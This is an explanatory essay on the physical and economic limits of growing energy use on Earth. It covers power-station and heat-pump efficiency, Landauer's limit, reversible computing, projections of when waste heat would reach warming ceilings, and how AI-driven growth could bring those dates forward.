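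Nuclear reactors usually make cooler steam. At 285 °C the efficiency limit is 47%, so a station with a perfect turbine would still add 2.1 W of heat per watt of electricity, compared with 3 W at the usual 33%.

Real power stations fall short of the limit partly because the flame must be hotter than the steam it heats, and this drop in temperature wastes some of the heat's ability to do work. Cullen put the average efficiency in 2005 at 34% for coal and 40% for gas. The best gas power stations were approaching 60%, and he thought stations that burn fuel were unlikely to get much above 65%. Fuel cells could do better in principle, because they turn chemical energy into electricity without burning the fuel.

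### Heat pumps

A heat pump uses electricity to move heat from a cold place to a warm one. Outdoors, a liquid evaporates at low pressure and absorbs heat from the air. A compressor squeezes the vapour, which makes it hotter than the room. The vapour condenses indoors and releases its heat. A valve then lowers the liquid's pressure so that the cycle can start again.

A perfect heat pump is a Carnot engine running backwards. It delivers T₁/(T₁ − T₂) units of heat per unit of electricity, where T₁ is the absolute temperature at which it delivers heat and T₂ is that of the outdoor air. For a room at 20 °C and outdoor air at 0 °C, the ratio is 293/20 = 14.7. Radiators at 45 °C would lower it to 318/45 = 7.1, so large radiators, which can run cooler, save electricity. According to Cullen, a typical heat pump delivers three units and an ideal one can approach ten.

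Suppose a house needs 6 kW of warmth. A heat pump that delivers three units per unit of electricity draws 2 kW and takes the other 4 kW from the outdoor air. That 4 kW leaks back outdoors within about a day, so it isn't added heat. The only added heat comes from generating the electricity:

| Heating | Electricity used | Added heat, coal power | Added heat, nuclear power | Added heat, wind power |
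|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric heater | 6 kW | 15 kW | 18 kW | About 0 |
| Typical heat pump | 2 kW | 5 kW | 6 kW | About 0 |
| Perfect heat pump | 0.41 kW | 1.0 kW | 1.2 kW | About 0 |

A 90% efficient gas boiler would add 6.7 kW of heat. Replacing it with a heat pump that runs on nuclear power therefore avoids nearly all the carbon dioxide but only a tenth of the added heat.

Insulation reduces the amount of heat a house needs. A house that loses 300 W for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors needs 6 kW of heat when the difference is 20 °C. Reducing the loss to 50 W per degree brings this down to 1 kW, and people and appliances would supply some of that.

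### Savings across the whole energy system

Cullen and Allwood (2010), in *Theoretical efficiency limits in energy conversion devices*, calculated that the world's conversion devices were only 11% efficient overall, measured by exergy (the ability to do work) rather than energy. Perfect devices could therefore save almost 90% of the energy the world uses.

In his thesis, Cullen estimated how much energy each type of device could theoretically save. He traced the 475 EJ that the world used in 2005 through each type, then multiplied the device's energy efficiency by a quality factor, which for heat comes from Carnot's formula, and by the efficiency of supplying the fuel or electricity. Gas burners, for example, turned 64% of their fuel's energy into useful heat, but the quality factor was only 21% because much of that heat was lukewarm. Multiplying the two gives 13%, or 12% after losses in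 supplying the gas. The theoretical saving was therefore 88% of the 47 EJ that gas burners used, or 41 EJ.

| Purpose | Energy used in 2005 | Overall efficiency (exergy) | Theoretical saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 233 EJ | 10% | 210 EJ |
| Motion | 175 EJ | 17% | 145 EJ |
| Cooling, light and electronics | 67 EJ | 2% | 65 EJ |
| Total | 475 EJ | 11% | 420 EJ |

The largest losses, 172 EJ, came from heat transfer, such as using a flame at over 1,000 °C to warm a room to 20 °C. Combustion lost another 128 EJ, and friction only 22 EJ. The 11% is approximate because Cullen had to adjust device efficiencies from 1990. The more recent database by Brockway and colleagues gives 16% for 2020, which would lower the theoretical saving to 84%.

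In *Reducing energy demand*, Cullen, Allwood and Borgstein (2011) used simple engineering models to estimate how much energy each passive system would need after design changes they considered achievable in practice. They estimated a total saving of 73% of world energy use. Cullen's thesis reached the same figure and found large savings in better insulation and lighter vehicles.

If savings of 89% and 73% were both possible together, the second would apply only to the energy left after the first, so the world would need 11% × 27% = 3% of the energy it uses now. This 34-fold gain combines practical changes to buildings and vehicles with devices that nobody could build.

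Studies of real technology give smaller savings. According to *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency*, the United Kingdom's final energy demand would fall by 25% if devices reached their technical limits, with two-thirds of the saving in transport. Final energy excludes losses in power stations, and technical limits allow smaller savings than thermodynamic ones. *Energy demand reduction options for meeting national zero emission targets* also considers changes in demand, and finds that the country could use 52% less energy in 2050 than in 2020 without lowering people's quality of life. Energy use would then be 40 GJ per person a year, or about 1,270 W, compared with a world average of 55 GJ.

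The table shows how long each saving would postpone the heat ceiling if the whole world achieved it once and energy use otherwise grew by 2% a year.

| Change | Energy saved | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Devices reach technical limits (UK estimate) | 25% | 14 years |
| Lower demand by 2050 (UK estimate) | 52% | 37 years |
| Practical changes to passive systems | 73% | 65 years |
| Perfect conversion devices | 89% | 110 years |
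| Both of the last two | 97% | 176 years |

### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

A bit of data is either 0 or 1. To erase it, a computer sets it to 0 whatever it was before. If both values were equally likely, two possible states become one, and the bit's entropy falls by k × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. As when water freezes, surroundings at temperature T must receive at least T times that fall in entropy as heat:

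kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed this in 1961. Ordinary computers lose information all the time. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of adding 2 and 2 to get 4. Since 1 and 3 also make 4, a computer that keeps only the sum can't recover the original numbers.

In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested Landauer's limit with a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre wide. A focused laser held the bead in one of two neighbouring traps, which represented 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the traps, pushed the bead to one side and raised the barrier again. Quick erasures released more heat than the minimum, kT ln 2, but as the researchers slowed the process, the average heat levelled off at about that value. The 2020 survey *Energy Efficient Computing Systems*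 also reports magnetic logic that operates near the limit. These experiments support the principle, but a useful computer would also have to be fast and reliable.

### Where current chips stand

Nearly all computer chips use a technology called CMOS, in which each change from 0 to 1 or back charges or discharges a tiny amount of electrical storage in the transistors and wires. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, puts the energy of one such switch at about a million times Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected estimates for several operations:

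| Operation | Energy | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ J | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit calculation | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ J | 52 million |
| Reading one bit from a memory chip | 5 × 10⁻¹² J | 1.7 billion |

The calculation involves many bits, so its multiple doesn't show how far it is from its own minimum energy. However, moving data can take much more energy than calculating with it, as the table shows.

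Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS could become. They assumed that a 4-bit calculation has to switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors and charge the same number of wires, and that each switch needs 10 to 350 times kT ln 2 of energy to be reliable. They sampled values at random from these and other ranges and got a limit about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the real figure could easily be 40 or 1,000.

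Calculations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, but only every 2.7 years since. At the slower pace, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years from 2023, and efficiency would already have doubled in the three years since then. Even a millionfold gain would take only 54 years.

### Computing without erasing

A computer that never erased data would avoid Landauer's limit, but its memory would soon fill up with intermediate results. Charles Bennett found a way round this in 1973. The computer runs a calculation forwards, copies the answer into blank memory and then runs the calculation backwards. This returns the memory that held the intermediate results to its blank state without erasing any data. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) concludes that such reversible computing has no known minimum energy in classical physics.

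Running everything backwards doubles the work, and limited memory raises it further. In *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) divide a long calculation into equal stages and let the computer save its complete state at the end of some of them. With room for eight saved states, a computer that erases nothing can complete at most 128 stages and finish with only the answer in memory. By Bennett's method this takes 2,187 steps, 17 times as many as running the calculation once. Each additional saved state doubles the maximum number of stages but nearly triples the number of steps.

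Some erasing can therefore save energy. Suppose the computer has room for four saved states, and erasing one uses as much energy as eight reversible steps. If a reversible step uses one unit of energy, erasing after every stage uses 1 + 8 = 9 units per stage, or 36 for four stages. Doing four stages reversibly takes nine steps, and one erasure at the end brings the total to 17 units. Thumann and Soloveichik prove that repeating such blocks is the best strategy for long calculations. If an erasure uses no more energy than a reversible step, the computer should erase after every stage.

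The hardware also has to change. A normal chip connects each circuit suddenly to its full voltage V and loses ½CV² as heat, where C is the circuit's capacitance, or ability to store charge. An adiabatic chip raises the voltage gradually over a time t and later returns most of the charge to the power supply. If R is the circuit's resistance, the loss is:

E = (RC/t) × CV²

An adiabatic chip that charges its circuits over a time of 20 × RC (resistance times capacitance) loses a tenth as much energy as a normal chip. Erasing data in an adiabatic chip usually means dumping its charge, which wastes the full switching energy, a million times more than Landauer's limit of kT ln 2. Thornton points out that reversible logic, which avoids erasing data, can therefore save energy long before chips approach that limit.

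The main drawback is lower speed. A chip at half speed uses half the energy per operation and a quarter of the power, so four such chips do twice the work of one full-speed chip on the same power. Getting 100 times as much computing from the same power would take 10,000 times as many chips. As chips slow down, each operation takes longer and loses more energy to leakage, the small current that flows even when nothing switches. Eventually this cancels the benefit. Most adiabatic designs also need about twice as many transistors, and an efficient power supply that produces several carefully timed waves. Engineers still design most of these circuits by hand. Thornton wrote software to convert ordinary circuits with energy as the main goal, because he found none that did this.

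Vaire, a British start-up, has built one of the most advanced prototypes. Kahn (2025) reported in May 2025 that the company expected its technology to halve the electricity needed for many computations. In a test that August, its Ice River chip used about 30% less energy than a normal chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. eeNews Europe reports that the chip's logic consisted of simple circuits such as adders because Vaire had put more effort into the power supply. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a set of capacitors. If these are ratios of normal energy use to the chip's, the savings were 29% for the adder and 44% for the capacitors, so only the capacitors, which do no computing, came close to the 50% Vaire expected.

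A 30% saving is modest. AMD's Piledriver processors, sold from 2012, already saved 24% with a clock circuit that recycles energy, according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*. FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates of up to a 4,000-fold gain and says Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Vaire expects all computation to be reversible within 15 years. But in 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's early chips as proof of concept, and the engineers Science News interviewed expect progress to be slow.

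### Which services have a minimum

A service has a minimum energy use that better design cannot lower if it leaves something with more energy or less entropy than before. Aluminium holds more chemical energy than its ore, a lifted load holds more gravitational energy, and an erased bit has less entropy. A traveller who ends a trip at the height where it began, or a room that stays at the same temperature, has gained no energy, so all the energy used went into losses that better design could reduce.

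| Service | Physical minimum | Typical use now |
|---|---|---|
| Making 1 kg of aluminium from its oxide | 31 MJ | About 50 MJ of electricity |
| Lifting a tonne by 100 m | 0.98 MJ | 1.1 to 1.2 MJ with a motor that is 80% to 90% efficient |
| Freezing 1 kg of water in a 20 °C kitchen | 24 kJ | About 100 kJ |
| Feeding one person | About 120 W of food energy | Much more, including farming and cooking |
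| Erasing one bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | About a million times as much |
| Travelling 10 km on level ground | None | 20 MJ in a petrol car |
| Keeping a room warm | None | Several kilowatts in a poorly insulated house |
| Reversible computing | None known | Prototypes only |

The minimum energy for one process isn't always the minimum for the service it provides. Recycled aluminium needs only melting, and a window frame can be made of wood instead of aluminium. Food is harder to replace, but ten billion people need only 1.2 TW of food energy, and crops grown in sunlight add little heat.

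### Can people get ever more value from each joule?

*Can Economic Growth Last?*, a post on Murphy's blog, attributes economic growth beyond the growth in energy use to efficiency and "everything else", such as finance and innovation. Murphy extends his argument about lamps to other devices. Electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient, and he expects most technologies to improve by much less than a factor of ten.

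Murphy probably underestimates the possible gains, because a better motor is only one way to improve a journey. Lovins disputes the common assumption among economists that efficiency is a dwindling resource in *How big is the energy efficiency resource?* (2018). But the 34-fold gain calculated above would support only 176 years of growth at 2% a year, so Murphy is right about any service that people keep wanting more of in the same form.

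However, services can change in kind. A return flight from London to New York might take 17 GJ per passenger, while a three-hour video call with 200 W of equipment takes about 2 MJ, thousands of times less. The call can't replace a visit to hug a relative, but some people might prefer it for discussing a contract. A better medicine, song or computer program can also be worth more than an older one without taking more energy to make or use. No known physical law limits how much people can value what they get from a joule.

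*Can Exponential Economic Growth Continue Forever?* treats the capacity to increase entropy as the only resource that nothing can replace, and calculates that the matter in the solar system or the Milky Way would allow 4,000 to 7,000 years of growth at 2%. After that, the economy could keep growing only if growth no longer required more energy, which the paper considers possible. The calculation leaves out waste heat, which would bring a civilisation that stayed on Earth to the same point within a few centuries.

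Murphy accepts that activities such as counselling and trading art need few physical resources, but doubts that they can grow without limit. If half the economy depends on physical resources when energy use stops growing, and the whole economy keeps growing by 2.3% a year, the physical share falls to 5% after a century and 0.5% after two. Food, energy and materials would then cost almost nothing compared with people's incomes. Murphy finds this absurd, because one rich person could buy them all up and raise the price.

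This argument about markets is weaker than Murphy's argument about efficiency. Food could keep its present price while incomes rose, and laws could stop anyone from cornering the supply. Murphy more plausibly expects that people with more money would bid up the price of scarce land, energy and materials, which would keep those goods from shrinking to a negligible share of the economy. In one of his scenarios, activities that need few resources can never exceed 75% of the economy. If they started at half, the economy could only double before it stopped growing. But he calls the 75% arbitrary, and no physical law determines the share.

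## When growth would reach the ceiling

If world energy use kept growing at its 2025 rate of 1.3% to 1.7% a year, it would reach 4,000 TW, the ceiling for 6 °C of warming, in about 310 to 410 years. At 0.5% a year it would take more than 1,000 years, and at 10% about 50. The date depends much more on the growth rate than on the temperature limit. Nobody can forecast growth over centuries, so any published date holds only if the growth rate it assumes lasts.

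### How fast energy use is growing

Growth in energy use has slowed from its 75-year average of 2.4% a year. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026) puts the average for the decade before 2025 at 1.4%. The IEA attributes the even slower growth in 2025 to a weaker world economy, less extreme temperatures in some regions and the rapid spread of efficient technology. Growth in the United States was unusually fast, partly because of data centres.

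The world economy grew 14-fold over the same 75 years, or 3.5% a year, according to the Energy Institute. Energy use grew more slowly, at 2.4% a year, so energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, fell by 1.1% a year. Murphy finds the same rate of decline in other data.

Added heat is currently growing more slowly than energy use. By the IEA's figures, renewable and nuclear energy met nearly 60% of the growth in demand in 2025, leaving about 40% for fossil fuels. Total demand grew by 1.3% and fossil fuels supply 86% of it, so their use grew by only about 0.4 × 1.3 / 0.86 = 0.6%. This pattern could not continue all the way to the ceiling, which is thousands of terawatts, because sunlight and wind on land might supply only 23 to 114 TW by the estimate that Hein and Rudelle use.

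If the growth rate keeps falling, energy use may never reach the ceiling. If growth starts at a rate g and the rate halves every H years, energy use levels off at e^(gH/ln 2) times its present level. With a starting rate of 1.5% a year that halves every 50 years, energy use would level off at about three times its present level, or 59 TW. With the same starting rate, it would reach 4,000 TW only if the rate took at least 245 years to halve.

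### Years to each ceiling

The table uses the formula t = ln(k)/g, where k is the ceiling divided by present use of 20 TW. The table treats all energy use as added heat. All the ceilings except the one for boiling include climate feedbacks.

| Limit | Ceiling | 0.5% growth | 1% | 2% | 2.3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 670 TW | 700 years | 350 | 176 | 153 | 35 |
| 6 °C | 4,000 TW | 1,060 years | 530 | 265 | 230 | 53 |
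| 12 °C | 8,000 TW | 1,200 years | 600 | 300 | 260 | 60 |
| Runaway greenhouse | 12,000 to 26,000 TW | 1,280 to 1,430 years | 640 to 720 | 320 to 360 | 280 to 310 | 64 to 72 |
| Water boils | 221,000 TW | 1,860 years | 930 | 465 | 405 | 93 |

The ceiling for boiling is 330 times the ceiling for 1 °C, but reaching it takes less than three times as long. By contrast, cutting the growth rate from 10% to 0.5% makes the time to reach each ceiling 20 times as long.

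Most of the uncertainties in the earlier steps therefore have little effect on the date. The likely range of climate sensitivity puts the ceiling for 6 °C between 3,000 and 4,800 TW, which energy use growing at 2% a year would reach in 250 to 274 years. Counting the warming that greenhouse gases have already caused makes the date 13 years earlier. If half of all energy came from sources that add no heat, the date would be 35 years later.

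The table shows when energy use would reach each ceiling. Because the oceans delay the warming, the Earth would reach the temperature later.

### The published projections

In the best-known projection, Murphy finds that energy use growing 2.3% a year would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He calculates that if the same growth continued, people would use the entire output of the Sun after 1,300 years and that of every star in the Milky Way 1,100 years later. Reaching every star in that time is impossible, because even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

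Murphy's projection of energy growth continuing until boiling is deliberately absurd, as UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits* explains. He expects energy use to peak and then decline, possibly within decades. With climate feedbacks included, the projected growth would start a runaway greenhouse effect about 100 years before his date for boiling.

Chaisson's 2008 paper estimated about 3 °C of warming within 1,000 years. Balbi and Lingam cite a more specific result from it, about 10 °C in 350 years if energy trends stay similar. The two figures are compatible. If energy use grew 2% a year from 16 TW, roughly what the world used in 2008, warming would reach 3 °C after 290 years and 10 °C after 350, leaving out feedbacks. Growth of only 0.6% a year would cause 3 °C within 1,000 years.

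Hein and Rudelle project economic output instead of energy use. They fitted a curve to world data from 1960 to 2015 and found that output rises in proportion to energy use raised to the power 1.48. Each 1% of economic growth therefore takes 1/1.48 = 0.68% more energy. The Energy Institute's 75-year totals give almost the same exponent, since ln(14)/ln(6) = 1.47. At 2% economic growth, energy use grows by 1.35% a year.

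They calculate four limits to output, but only two of them come from heat. The other two apply if fusion and solar power satellites never work on a large scale, so that the supply of renewable energy limits the economy. The heat limits assume that they do work:

| Warming from greenhouse gases | Largest possible economy, compared with 2017 | 3% economic growth | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 1,784 times | 253 years | 378 years | 752 years |
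| 2 °C | 7,003 times | 300 years | 447 years | 890 years |

These results already include a lot of decoupling of energy use from economic growth. In the second row, the economy grows 7,000-fold while energy use grows about 400-fold, so each joule produces 17 times as much output as in 2017. At 2% growth, including climate feedbacks would shorten the time to reach the ceiling by about 60 years in both cases.

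Balbi and Lingam conclude that a planet like the Earth could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by around 1% a year. They count from the start of exponential growth, which for the Earth they put at around 1800, when people used about 0.7 TW. By their formula, 1% growth from then on would cause 6 °C of warming after about 970 years. Energy use has grown by about 1.5% a year since 1800, so 1% growth from today would cause 6 °C of warming after about 630 years, or 530 with feedbacks.

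They also calculate how long such a planet could keep its liquid water, and again get less than 1,000 years. That calculation uses their mistaken ceiling of 320 to 1,000 TW. Using the runaway thresholds from climate models would give 980 to 1,060 years after 1800 for the Earth, so correcting the ceiling changes the result only slightly.

The projections differ less when they use the same limit and starting point. The last column shows how long from now energy use would take to reach 4,000 TW at each projection's growth rate.

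| Projection | Growth in energy use | Published result | Years from now to 4,000 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy | 2.3% | Boiling in just over 400 years | 230 |
| Chaisson | About 2% | 10 °C in 350 years | 265 |
| Hein and Rudelle | 1.35% (2% economic growth) | Limit to output in 378 to 447 years | 390 |
| Balbi and Lingam | 1% | Under 1,000 years, counted from about 1800 | 530 |

### What happens if the population stops growing

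Abbot and Malani, a climate scientist and an economist, asked what the growth in energy use consists of. They start from an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

P = N × y / A

P is the power people use, N is the population and y is income per person. A is the productivity of power, meaning the economic output per watt. Multiplying the population by income per person gives total output, and dividing by output per watt gives the power. Growth rates in such an equation simply add and subtract. For 1965 to 2020 they are:

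power 2.07% = population 1.54% + income per person 1.73% − productivity 1.20%

Demographers expect the world's population to stop growing within decades. If it did and the other two rates stayed the same, power would grow by only 1.73 − 1.20 = 0.53% a year. This is how fast power use per person has been rising, so subtracting population growth from power growth gives the same number.

Abbot and Malani conclude that the Earth would then take 1,500 to 2,000 years to become uninhabitable, but their formula for a runaway greenhouse gives 1,300 to 1,440 years. Energy use would reach 4,000 TW in about 1,000 years.

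Power would stop growing if income grew only as fast as productivity, at 1.2% a year. Slowing income growth to 1.36%, which Abbot and Malani say in one passage would be enough, would still leave power growing by 0.16% a year. Power would also stay constant if income kept growing by 1.73% a year and the population shrank by 0.53% a year, but they do not recommend this, as only about 40 million people would be left after 1,000 years.

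The identity can't show whether past growth rates will last. Over 1,000 years, energy productivity growth of 1.2% a year would make each watt produce 160,000 times as much output as today, and income growth of 1.73% a year would make people 33 million times as rich. Energy use would reach the ceiling later if income grew more slowly, and sooner if productivity did.

### Why one model's answers run from under 100 years to never

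Abbot and Malani next tried to predict productivity instead of assuming that it keeps its past growth rate. They used a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for how inputs combine into output:

Y = A × K^0.538 × L^0.442 × P^0.0199

Y is total output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is the number of workers and P is power. A now stands for total factor productivity, which covers everything that makes all the inputs more productive together, such as knowledge and organisation. The exponents are estimates from data on 66 countries between 1965 and 2019.

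Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when its input rises by 1%. If firms minimise costs, it also equals the input's share of output. Power's share is about 2%, so in this model doubling the world's power supply raises output by only 1.4%.

The model fixes the growth of output, capital and the workforce in advance, then calculates how much power people would need:

power growth = (output growth − productivity growth − 0.538 × capital growth − 0.442 × workforce growth) / 0.0199

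Dividing by 0.0199 is about the same as multiplying by 50, so a change in the brackets changes power growth by about 50 times as much. If productivity growth rises from 1.00% to 1.04% a year, power growth falls by about 0.04 × 50 = 2 percentage points, enough to cancel nearly all the growth in energy use since 1965. Nobody can measure past productivity growth that precisely, let alone predict it for centuries.

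In the model, productivity grows through research:

productivity growth = α × L^λ / A^β

The constant α (alpha) sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research, and β (beta) how much harder new advances become as knowledge accumulates. For productivity growth to settle at a steady rate, L^λ and A^β have to grow equally fast, which gives:

long-run productivity growth = λ × workforce growth / β

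Abbot and Malani set λ to 1 and tried several values of β. A β of 1.045 roughly reproduces the past productivity growth of 1% and brings the Earth to boiling in about 300 years, which implies power grows by about 3% a year. The other rates in the table follow from the two formulas above.

| β | Long-run productivity growth | Long-run power growth | Time to boiling in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
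| 2.5 | 0.42% | About 32% | Under 100 years |
| 1.1 | 0.95% | About 6% | Under 200 years |
| 1.045 | 1.00% | About 3% | About 300 years |
| 1 | 1.05% | About 1% | More than 1,000 years |
| 0.9 | 1.16% | About −5% | Never |

Published estimates of β range from 0.9 to 7.2 across industries, so they are compatible with every row. Abbot and Malani regard the dates as illustrations, not predictions.

The shortest and longest times are both unrealistic. In the first row, research slows down and people compensate by using 32% more power each year, even though doubling their power use raises output by only 1.4%. In a real economy, output would grow more slowly instead.

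The last two rows rely on a workforce that grows by about 1% a year to supply new ideas. If the population grew at the same rate, it would be about 180 trillion after 1,000 years, and people's bodies alone would give off 18,000 TW. Abbot and Malani acknowledge that population growth has a physical limit, and calculate that at 1% a year body heat would reach Murphy's limit in 1,400 years. Body heat would reach 4,000 TW in about 850 years. Natural sunlight could not grow enough food for so many people, so most of this heat would be added heat.

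### Can other inputs replace energy?

Under the production function, labour and capital can also replace energy almost without limit. Cutting the world's power use by 99.9%, to 20 GW or about 2.5 W per person, would reduce output by only 13%. In the row where the heat limit is never reached, power use falls by about 5% a year in the long run. After a century at that rate, it would be about 7 W per person, enough for one LED lamp, while output kept growing.

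Capital can replace some energy. Insulation, for example, reduces the need for fuel, and perfect engines, heaters and appliances could cut energy use by about 89%. But making aluminium from its ore takes at least 31 MJ per kilogram, however many workers and machines a factory has.

Abbot and Malani accept that their production functions break the laws of thermodynamics, but reply that functions with a thermodynamic limit would be just as sensitive to small changes. That may be true, but requiring a minimum amount of energy for physical goods would rule out the cases where the economy grows while power use shrinks towards zero.

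They also point out how much people have replaced some resources with others. Between 1960 and 2016, land use grew by only 0.07% a year, while output per unit of land grew by 3.85% a year, or almost ninefold in total. This is good evidence that an economy can outgrow a fixed physical input.

However, in the same data, nitrogen use, mainly for fertiliser, rose by 4.15% a year and power use by 2.07%. Making nitrogen fertiliser takes a lot of energy, so people partly replaced land with energy, but they have nothing comparable to replace energy with. Growth without more energy would have to come from efficiency and from less energy-intensive goods and services.

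### A model in which heat damages the economy

The heat itself could also slow economic growth. In *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, Curtis and Lugauer (2025) replaced carbon emissions with waste heat in a standard model of climate and the economy. In their model, warming reduces both output and the growth of technology. In the main case, technology improves by 1.9% a year and heat per unit of output falls by 0.4%, so heat grows by about 1.5% a year until warming slows the economy.

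An estimate of 1 to 2 °C of warming from waste heat by 2100 is far too high. Growth of 1.5% a year would raise energy use from 20 TW to about 64 TW by then. The extra 44 TW would warm the Earth by about 0.03 °C without feedbacks, or 0.07 °C with them.

The error comes from how they set the amount of heat in their temperature formula:

T = ((F(1 − γ) + pY/Γ) / 4σ)^(1/4)

F(1 − γ) is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, and pY/Γ is the heat from the economy. The formula resembles Murphy's but leaves out the 33 °C that he adds for the natural greenhouse effect. Sunlight alone then gives 255 kelvin, while the real average is 288. Curtis and Lugauer chose the constant p so that the formula gives 288 kelvin in 2022, which makes the economy's heat account for the whole greenhouse effect. That would take about 76,000 TW, or 3,800 times what people use.

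If that much waste heat grew by 1.5% a year, the Earth would at first warm by about 0.4 °C a year. The published warming is much slower, so the simulations must have started from less heat than the stated calibration implies. Their results for 2100 imply a starting value of roughly 1,000 TW, which is still 50 times too high. Starting from 20 TW would delay the warming by about 260 years at 1.5% growth, while including climate feedbacks would bring it forward by about 70 years.

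The dates in their results are therefore unreliable. In the main case, output per person is 19% lower in 2200 and 91% lower in 2400 than it would have been without warming. But after nearly four centuries of 1.9% growth, an economy without warming would be about 1,300 times as large as today's, so losing 91% of that would still leave people more than 100 times as rich as they are now.

One of their conclusions does not depend on the calibration. In the long run, output can grow only as fast as heat per unit of output falls. If output grows faster, total heat and the damage it causes keep rising until growth slows to that rate. If heat per unit of output does not fall, growth eventually stops. The conclusion assumes that waste heat stays on the Earth and that nothing else cools the planet.

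### Can output grow after energy use levels off?

Physicists and economists disagree much less about limits to energy use than about limits to economic output. In *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (2012), Murphy reconstructs a dinner conversation with an economics professor. As the blog post *Murphy on Growth Limits* points out, the two soon agreed that waste heat would limit energy use on Earth within centuries. They argued about whether the economy would also have to stop growing.

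The economist Noah Smith, who also studied physics, replied to Murphy the same year. He accepts that energy use can't grow forever, but denies that economists assume endless growth. A long-term trend in their models is one that lasts longer than a decade or two, so showing that growth can't last 400 years doesn't refute those models.

The professor at the dinner suggested that people could spend more of their lives in virtual worlds, where a better life needs little extra energy. Murphy answered that not everyone would want to, and that some would prefer real flowers. Noah Smith replies that this doesn't matter, because if 100 people refused and never became richer, everyone else's income could still rise, and total output with it.

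Murphy gives a better answer in UC San Diego's article, pointing out that virtual worlds need computers, bitcoin mining already uses enormous amounts of energy, and people will always need food. Food alone would not stop growth, because a fixed population needs a fixed amount. Computing would stop growth if each improvement in virtual life took proportionally more energy. Whether improvements would take that much is an open question, because reversible computing has no known minimum energy.

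Noah Smith also disputes Murphy's claim that someone could buy up all the energy if it became almost free. He points out that air is free, limited and essential, yet nobody tries to buy it all. Anyone who did would drive up the price and probably lose money.

He is right that buying up the whole supply would probably fail, but air is a poor comparison. Air is free because there is more than enough for everyone, while energy at the heat ceiling would be scarce. The price of energy could rise a lot without stopping growth in activities that use little of it.

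Part of the dispute is about what counts as growth. Murphy agrees that knowledge and quality of life could keep improving with constant energy use, but he calls this development rather than growth. Noah Smith considers it economic growth, so he thinks Murphy has conceded the argument. Abbot and Malani similarly object that output is not a physical quantity. Smith does expect growth to end eventually, because people may one day have all they want or change their own desires.

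The evidence so far does not fully support either side. Murphy doubts that all of the measured decoupling is real. Some economic growth rests on debt, which is a claim on future resources, and a study he cites found that much of Switzerland's apparent decoupling came from moving industry abroad. Moving industry can't explain the fall in energy intensity for the whole world, but that fall, at 1.1% a year, has not been fast enough to stop energy use from growing. Hein and Rudelle see no fundamental barrier to complete decoupling, but find little evidence of it worldwide.

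If economic growth slowed to 2% a year and energy intensity kept falling by 1.1% a year, energy use would grow by 0.9% a year and reach 4,000 TW in about 590 years. Energy use would stay constant only if intensity fell almost twice as fast as it has.

But energy use can keep growing for now and still stay well below the ceiling. *Limits to Clean Energy* estimates that if everyone used energy at a high American rate, the heat would come to about a third of a watt per square metre. That is 170 TW, more than eight times present use, and would warm the Earth by about 0.25 °C.

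### Much faster growth driven by AI

These dates could come much earlier if artificial intelligence greatly speeds up industrial growth. Some authors have linked such growth to waste heat, but few give dates.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, describe how AI could first lower total energy use and later raise it. Their formula for the total is:

total energy use = present use − energy AI saves + energy AI uses

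For example, they argue that planning better routes for cargo ships saves far more energy than the computing uses. They describe four possible futures. Without AI, energy use grows until ecosystems collapse. With AI, people could keep the savings, use the saved energy for more computing so that total use stays near its present level, or expand until energy use is just below the Earth's limit.

Zhu and Zhu give no terawatts or dates, but their formula shows that the savings are limited. AI can save at most the 20 TW that existing activities use, while its own energy use could keep growing. Even if it eliminated 90% of present use, growth of 2% a year would return use to today's level in about 115 years.

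Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, expects economic growth to reach a thermodynamic limit in less than 400 years. If the invention of an artificial superintelligence set off an explosion of growth, he estimates that the limit would be reached about 26 years after the invention. Energy use would have to grow by an average of 20% a year to reach 4,000 TW in that time.

The 15% annual growth that Nachtrieb and Smith think AI could bring applies to electricity alone. The world now uses about 3 TW of electricity, and at that rate this would reach 4,000 TW in about 48 years.

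Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* reports an even faster estimate by Damon Binder. He used tables of what each industry buys from the others to work out how quickly an economy could reproduce itself if machines did all the work, and found that it could double in size about once a year. If energy use also doubled every year, it would grow from 20 TW to 4,000 TW in less than eight years. If energy use instead followed Hein and Rudelle's relationship between energy and output, that growth would take about 11 years. If an automated economy started with a thousandth of the world's energy use, its use would have to double ten times just to match the world's present use.

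Neither fossil fuels nor renewable energy on land could sustain this much growth, so people would have to build fusion plants or solar power satellites fast enough to match it. Nobody has yet shown that either can work on a large scale.

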